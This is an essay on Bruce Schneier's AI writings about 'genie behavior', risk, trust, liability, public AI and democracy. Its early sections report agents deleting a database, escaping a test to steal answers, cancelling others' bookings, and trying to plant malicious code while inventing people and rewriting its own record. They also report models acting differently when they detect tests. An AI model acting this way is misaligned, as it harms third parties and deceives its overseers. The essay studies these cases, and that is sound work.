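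Schneier thinks this can happen with any goal, because nobody ever states all the conditions. A person getting someone a coffee knows not to buy a plantation or snatch a cup from a stranger. He compares AI to the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded, and has named the problem *genie behavior*, meaning that an AI completes a task in a way its user did not want or intend.

In *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan give three cases from that year. One agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. An OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers to a hacking test. A third agent got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. Schneier and Raghavan want developers to measure a "genie coefficient," the distance between what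 an agent does and what the person meant, because ordinary benchmarks may record only whether the agent finished the task.

Schneier calls hacking that an AI does without being asked the worse of the two dangers, because it could go unnoticed. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed cars to recognize an emissions test and behave differently during it, and the cheat went undetected for years. An AI told to maximize performance while passing the test might find the same trick, and the company, unaware of it, would be pleased with the result.

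He also says that mistakes which once came from badly specified rewards would today come from bad prompting. That is too simple, because the rewards a developer uses in training shape how the model approaches every task, and a careful prompt for one task may not undo a bad habit.

### Why he dislikes "going rogue"

Schneier objects to news reports of AI "going rogue" because the phrase takes responsibility away from whoever gave the instructions, often the AI companies. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), he examined reports that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government site. The agent was looking for a health statistic, and the file it eventually downloaded was public.

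He has a point about the headlines, but Transluce, the research group whose report led to the stories, also found that the agent had probed the site for vulnerabilities and got around its controls on automated access. A person who did that would be expected to explain it, even if the file was public. Schneier's own usage was also slow to change. The August 2026 Crypto-Gram has an item on measuring "the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue," whereas the October issue has one on "Genie-Like Behavior."

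Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra reject the phrase for a different reason. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), they argue that a language model extends whatever plan it has begun and can't check whether the plan still makes sense. On their account, the model's limits cause the problem, so better instructions would only partly help.

The most detailed test of Schneier's view is an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless.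 The maintainer refused the code.

The institute published the exact prompt. After reading it, Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. The institute's staff had left internet access on and switched off safeguards against cyberattacks, which supports his view on responsibility.

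In October the institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, which did not lower the attack rate. Yet when they asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

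Vague instructions alone can't easily explain this, but the finding counts against only one of the two versions of Schneier's account. Sometimes he writes as if the AI does harm because it doesn't understand the context, as with the coffee. But the genie in the stories often understands the wish and grants it badly anyway, and the replayed runs look more like that. If that's what happened, clearer prompts won't be enough, and developers will have to train models to act on what the models evidently know.

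Schneier's posts on the incident and on genie behavior came before the follow-up. His closest thing to a reply is a September remark that trustworthy AI will have to respect "all sorts of implicit constraints and restrictions," which attributes at least part of the problem to the model. His complaint about blame still holds either way, because the companies both train and prompt the models.

### Does he think AI could be catastrophic?

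In May 2023 Schneier signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Two days after the statement's release, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing AI with other risks, and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was a low bar. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction," and told himself not to sign group statements again.

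Schneier did not rule out catastrophe. He worried about AI and robots that act physically on the world and share the same flaws, because one attack can work on all of them at once. But he also quoted his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, where he wrote that fear of AI reflects our own society. In the book, he repeated the roboticist Rodney Brooks's joke that annoying, grumpy and belligerent machines will come before truly dangerous ones, and concluded that people would see any new risks coming.

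That September he and Sanders published an essay in *The New York Times*, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. They divided the debate into doomsayers who fear extinction, reformers concerned with present harms, and "warriors" who think about business and national security. Schneier and Sanders largely sympathized with the reformers.

Schneier surprisingly endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. One longtime reader of his blog had thought him scornful of such fears. Schneier called it "a sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI" and added that both skeptics and believers needed to understand its arguments. He didn't say that its conclusion was right.

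His position in 2026 is close to the one he held in 2023. At the end of September he wrote that he was "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology" than about AI that acts autonomously. This seems to conflict with the DEF CON essay, where AI that hacks without being asked is the worse danger. The two are consistent if he means that people are the bigger threat now and that AI acting alone may become one. His sense of urgency has grown. In 2018 he was "less worried about AI" than about other technology, but he now says that AI is getting better at hacking "scarily fast."

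Those who think he underrates the risk can argue from his own premises. He believes that people can never fully specify a goal, that agents pursue goals tirelessly, and that nobody can outsmart a genie. Yudkowsky and Soares believe much the same, and add that a superhuman AI would have aims nobody chose and would hide them until it was too strong to stop. They think experience with weaker systems may not help, because any safety method has to work the first time people try it on an AI that could defeat them.

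Schneier's answer in 2023 was in effect that the warnings would come early enough. The incidents of 2026 partly support that view, since the annoying machines did arrive first and a human maintainer stopped the worst attack in the British test. But he now also says of unasked hacks that "we might never know it happened," which is hard to reconcile with early warnings. In the institute's follow-up, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often described the situation as a test, which makes it harder to know how they would behave in a situation they took to be real.

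## Who does Schneier think should control AI?

Schneier wants governments to control the companies that build and use AI, because he doesn't expect those companies to put their users first. He made the case in *AI and Trust*, a talk he posted on his blog in December 2023, and has repeated most of it since.

### The argument from trust

Schneier starts by separating two kinds of trust. *Interpersonal trust* is reliance on a person's character and intentions, as when someone lets a friend carry a package across town. *Social trust* is reliance on predictable behavior, and it lets people hand the same package to a postal worker they have never met. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while laws and security technologies support social trust. Large societies depend on social trust because nobody can know everyone.

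Schneier says people think of brands as friends, although a company only provides a service and will behave as badly as the law and its reputation allow. He expects AI to make this mistake more common, because a chatbot talks like a person and a personal assistant will also have information about its user's moods and habits. He predicts that companies will exploit the confusion, much as they already sell places in search results. He calls such services double agents because they appear to work for the user while also working for their owners. The market rewards this behavior, so he concludes that government has to make AI trustworthy by regulating the organizations behind it.

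One of his examples is an assistant that recommends a hotel because the hotel pays the AI company a commission. Suppose a traveler tells the assistant about their insomnia and asks for a quiet room near a conference for under $200. One hotel fits best, but a noisier one pays the company 10% of each booking. The assistant recommends the noisier one and gives true reasons, such as the good breakfast and the short walk. A search engine would at least list other hotels below the paid one, but the assistant gives a single friendly answer, and the traveler may never find out about the commission.

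In the 2025 version, also called *AI and Trust*, Schneier adds that outsiders can corrupt an assistant too. Even if the AI company is honest, a criminal might plant text that sends the traveler to a fake hotel. He therefore treats trustworthy AI as a problem of integrity as well as incentives. He asks for minimum security standards and laws on how far an AI may spy on or manipulate its users.

### Does the argument need two kinds of trust?

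Clive Robinson, a frequent commenter, objected under the 2023 post that people who ride in taxis or eat in restaurants mostly do so because they see no risk, not because they trust anyone. In a later discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter defined trust as confidence that things will turn out as expected, whether they depend on a friend or a card machine. Under that definition, there are no separate categories of trust to confuse.

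Schneier's own examples also make it hard to separate social trust from interpersonal trust. He offers Uber as a case of social trust, saying it made taxi rides safer through surveillance and star ratings. But a star rating is a form of reputation, which he assigns to interpersonal trust.

His argument works even without a sharp line between the two kinds of trust, though. It requires only that people judge a speaker by signs such as warmth and confidence, and that these signs reveal little about a chatbot because its maker chose them.

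Another commenter in the same discussion made a better objection, that people who put up with companies may be resigned rather than fooled. Schneier gives no data on how many users think of chatbots as friends. If most users are resigned, warning them about false friendship won't achieve much. Regulation would still be justified, because people without an alternative also need protection. Schneier makes this point when he compares dependence on AI companies to dependence on the local police.

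Google's history gives some support to his prediction that companies will exploit users. In *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* (2023), he quotes a 1998 paper in which Google's founders warned that advertising income gives a search engine an incentive to provide poor results. Google then built its business on advertising.

### Laws for companies or laws for AIs

In 2023 Schneier complained that lawmakers, including those in the EU, "try to regulate the AIs and not the humans behind them." He repeated the complaint in 2025, after the EU had passed its AI Act.

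That criticism doesn't fit the Act well. The law does sort AI systems by risk, but it places duties on the providers that develop them and the deployers that use them. For example, it expects developers to respect website owners who don't want their content in training data. Schneier's own later *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the Swiss team behind a model called Apertus removed more than 2.5 million documents to comply. Their book *Rewiring Democracy* makes a more defensible criticism, that the Act protects human rights weakly and leaves companies ample loopholes.

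### Data fiduciaries

A transparency law might make the AI company disclose the hotel's commission. A fiduciary duty would go further and forbid the company to put the commission ahead of the traveler's interests. Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe such duties to their clients because they need to know intimate details about them to do their work. In 2023 Schneier wanted a similar duty for companies that hold people's data.

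The law professor Jack Balkin developed this idea before chatbots became popular. The abstract of his 2020 essay, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *Fiduciaries* (2020), lists duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. These duties would also bind anyone a company shares the data with.

Two other law professors, Khan and Pozen (2019), attacked the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, using Facebook as their main example. They thought a duty to users would divide the company's loyalties, because its directors already owe duties to shareholders, who profit from advertising that tracks users. In their summary of the essay, they add that Facebook, unlike a doctor, gives no expert advice and doesn't need so much personal data to run a network. They also feared that lawmakers who adopted the idea would neglect Facebook's business model and market dominance, which Khan and Pozen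 considered the real source of harm.

Andrew Tuch, another law professor, replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that the new duty would fall on the company, not its directors, who must already obey the law while pursuing profits. Goldman Sachs, for example, owes fiduciary duties to investors it advises, and its directors still serve its shareholders.

Tuch's reply seems right, and the contrast with doctors is weaker for AI than it was for Facebook. An assistant that plans a trip or discusses a diagnosis gives individual advice, and it needs personal information to do that well. Market power is a more serious worry, since a company can be loyal to its users and still be a monopoly. But Balkin says fiduciary rules can't replace antitrust law, and Schneier also wants to break up the technology monopolies. The 2025 version of *AI and Trust* leaves out the fiduciary passage,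 and Schneier doesn't explain why.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong?

In June 2026 Schneier and Sanders proposed a simpler rule in *The Guardian*. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), which Schneier reposted as *AI and Liability*, begins with a recent German ruling that held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. They agree with the ruling because Google's AI composes new text, as a newspaper does, and a newspaper is liable for what it prints, whereas a phone company isn't liable for what callers say.

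Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, just as it treats a human employee. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, the airline argued that the bot was a separate legal entity, and lost. If such defenses worked, companies would have a reason to replace their staff with AI to escape blame.

The proposal follows from Schneier's long-held view that companies fix problems that cost them money. He and Sanders accept that it might make AI doctors and lawyers unprofitable. They cite tests in which about 10% of Google's summaries contained mistakes. Since Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, they calculate that it produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure is probably too high, because they assume that every search produces a summary. They concede that most of the errors are harmless, but one summary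 falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he has sued.

The essay is vague about who counts as the deployer. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa will take responsibility if its shopping agent buys something the user doesn't want. A critic at the blog flyingpenguin replies in *Who is Liable for Flaws in an Op-Ed on AI Liability?* that the customer arguably deploys that agent, so by the essay's own rule the customer should pay. The critic would hold the company liable for malfunctions and the customer liable for purchases they authorized and later regretted.

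The same problem arises with the agent that took someone else's place in a full gym class. Its user deployed it, but Schneier usually blames such behavior on the AI companies. The essay also leaves open whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions, a dispute described in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

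Lawsuits also work better for MacIsaac than for someone who got the wrong opening hours for a restaurant. Hardly anyone sues over a wasted half hour, so enforcing Schneier's rule would also require regulators who can penalize a company for its overall error rate.

### Public AI

Schneier also wants people to have an alternative to corporate AI. By *public AI* he means a model built by and for the public and politically accountable to it. A free corporate chatbot doesn't qualify, and an open-source model doesn't necessarily qualify either. He wants everyone to be able to use a public model and build on it. The traveler could then ask an assistant that earns no commissions.

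According to Sanders and Schneier, the most advanced public AI model is Apertus, which Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center released in September 2025. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and about 80 others contributed. Sanders and Schneier estimate its computing cost at $36 million to $100 million, based on 6 to 10 million hours of chip time at $6 to $10 an hour, which a small, rich country can afford.

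Apertus is also much weaker than OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored 69.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while GPT-5 scored over 92%. In November 2025, in *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide*, Schneier and Sanders wrote that Apertus was about a year behind the big companies' models. Three months later they compared its scores to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT in 2022, which makes the gap closer to three years.

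*Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) reports that people had downloaded Apertus over 2.7 million times by May 2026. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. But Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies."

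This is awkward for Schneier and Sanders, who in June 2026 described public AI as a baseline that companies would have to match to win business. Apertus might set a baseline for openness or respect for copyright, but few travelers would accept a worse assistant for those reasons. Public ownership also wouldn't stop a criminal from sending travelers to a fake hotel.

Apertus doesn't fully meet Schneier's definition either. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that its scientists deliberately keep it independent of Swiss politicians, and suggest that a fully public AI would accept political oversight like a public water agency's. The team itself wrote the model's charter of values, then checked it with a survey of about 140 residents. To train Apertus to follow the charter, the team had a model from the Chinese company Alibaba score its answers.

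Such oversight also has dangers. *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) reports that the US health department hired the data company Palantir to flag grant applications that conflict with the Trump administration's ideology. An administration that does this might also interfere with a public model under its control. Schneier wants public AI to exist alongside corporate AI, which limits the danger but doesn't remove it.

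He and Sanders oppose another route to public control, Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take half the stock of the leading AI companies. They argue that the government would then want those companies to be as profitable as possible. They note that Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies and doesn't seem to have made them greener. They would rather the government tax AI, for instance through a tax on data centers' energy use, and build public models. But a government that relied on the tax would also benefit from the industry's growth, so their alternative would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

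### AI and democracy

In *Rewiring Democracy*, Schneier and Sanders argue that AI gives more power to whoever uses it, so it can either spread power or concentrate it. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, they mention congressional challengers who used AI in 2024 to write blog posts and make personalized robocalls, work that once took a well-funded campaign. Legislators could use AI to write bills without help from lobbyists, or party leaders could use it to dictate what the bills contain. Government agencies can use AI to approve or refuse medical treatment faster. Judges can use AI as a research tool, but Schneier and Sanders worry about the judiciary depending on one company's product. Citizens can use it to organize and to watch officials, who may use it to brush them off.

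Their most developed case is Japan. In 2024 a 33-year-old engineer, Takahiro Anno, ran for governor of Tokyo with an AI avatar that answered 8,600 questions from voters during a 17-day livestream. He came fifth of 56 candidates. His party, Team Mirai, won 11 seats in the lower house in early 2026. By September, voters had completed 16,000 policy interviews with its chatbot, and the party had changed its platform in response to some of them. These figures show that people will talk to a political AI and that a party can act on the results, but not how many votes the AI won.

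In *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026), Schneier and Sanders describe arms races in which both sides use AI and the AI companies profit whichever side is ahead. One example is Brazil, where courts have used AI since at least 2019 to sort cases and do legal research. The supreme court's backlog fell in 2025 to its lowest level in 33 years, but lawyers use AI too, and the number of new cases grew by nearly 40% in five years. Schneier and Sanders give no comparison to show how much of either change AI caused.

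More than 150,000 Germans used Wahl.chat, an AI guide to the parties' positions, in its first four months. Researchers who tested such tools before the 2025 election found bias and made-up information in the answers. A reader who looked up the study reported that the tools misstated party positions in a quarter to half of cases. Germany already had a reliable official guide, so a chatbot that makes such mistakes may leave voters worse informed.

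Reviewers of the book have noticed similar problems. *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025) faults Schneier and Sanders for cataloging AI products without evaluating how well they work, and for proposing vague remedies such as "transparency." In *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (2025), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks objects to their premise that democracy is an information system for turning individual preferences into policy. She argues that people form their preferences by taking part in politics, so an AI that votes for them would remove something valuable. Robert Diab, in *Rewiring Democracy*, argues that legislation often depends on messy compromises and deliberately vague wording that AI can't tidy up. He finds their chapter on government agencies more convincing because it compares AI with real bureaucracies rather than ideal ones.

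Team Mirai's chatbot partly addresses Eubanks's criticism, because it questions voters and can challenge their opinions instead of just recording them. Her objection to AI that votes on people's behalf still stands.

### The midterms and the market

Schneier and Sanders spent much of 2026 writing about the US midterm elections. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), they urged candidates of both parties to campaign against the harms of corporate AI. The Trump administration had ordered federal officials to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them, although more than 70% of likely voters in a 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators involved. In September they argued that candidates should also use AI to listen to voters, as Team Mirai does, but they found hardly any Americans doing so.

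In *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), they also predicted a widening gap between the parties in their use of AI, with Republicans "poised to exploit the technology," a phrase quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In October 2026, they examined campaign finance records and found that 523 federal candidates and campaigns had paid AI vendors at least $17 million since 2020. OpenAI's political customers leaned slightly Republican, and Anthropic's were Democratic by nearly two to one. These payments don't show the predicted gap, but they can't refute the forecast, because campaigns don't have to disclose the AI that their consultants and media firms use. At least $80 million had gone into ads with AI-generated media, far more than the AI payments in the records.

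At the end of November, Schneier blamed the economic system more directly. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), he argues that whether AI helps or harms people depends partly on the technology but mostly on the economy around it. He says chatbots flatter their users and present themselves as people because companies designed them to increase profit and market share. He repeats his usual remedies of liability, breakups, taxes and public AI, and adds that some of the work may require "stepping outside the confines of the market system," but doesn't say what that would involve.

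The essay also shows a problem with the argument he began in 2023. All his remedies need a government willing to act against the AI companies, but he now writes that very little will get done "as long as money controls politics." He has written in detail about what such a government should do, but much less about how Americans could get one.
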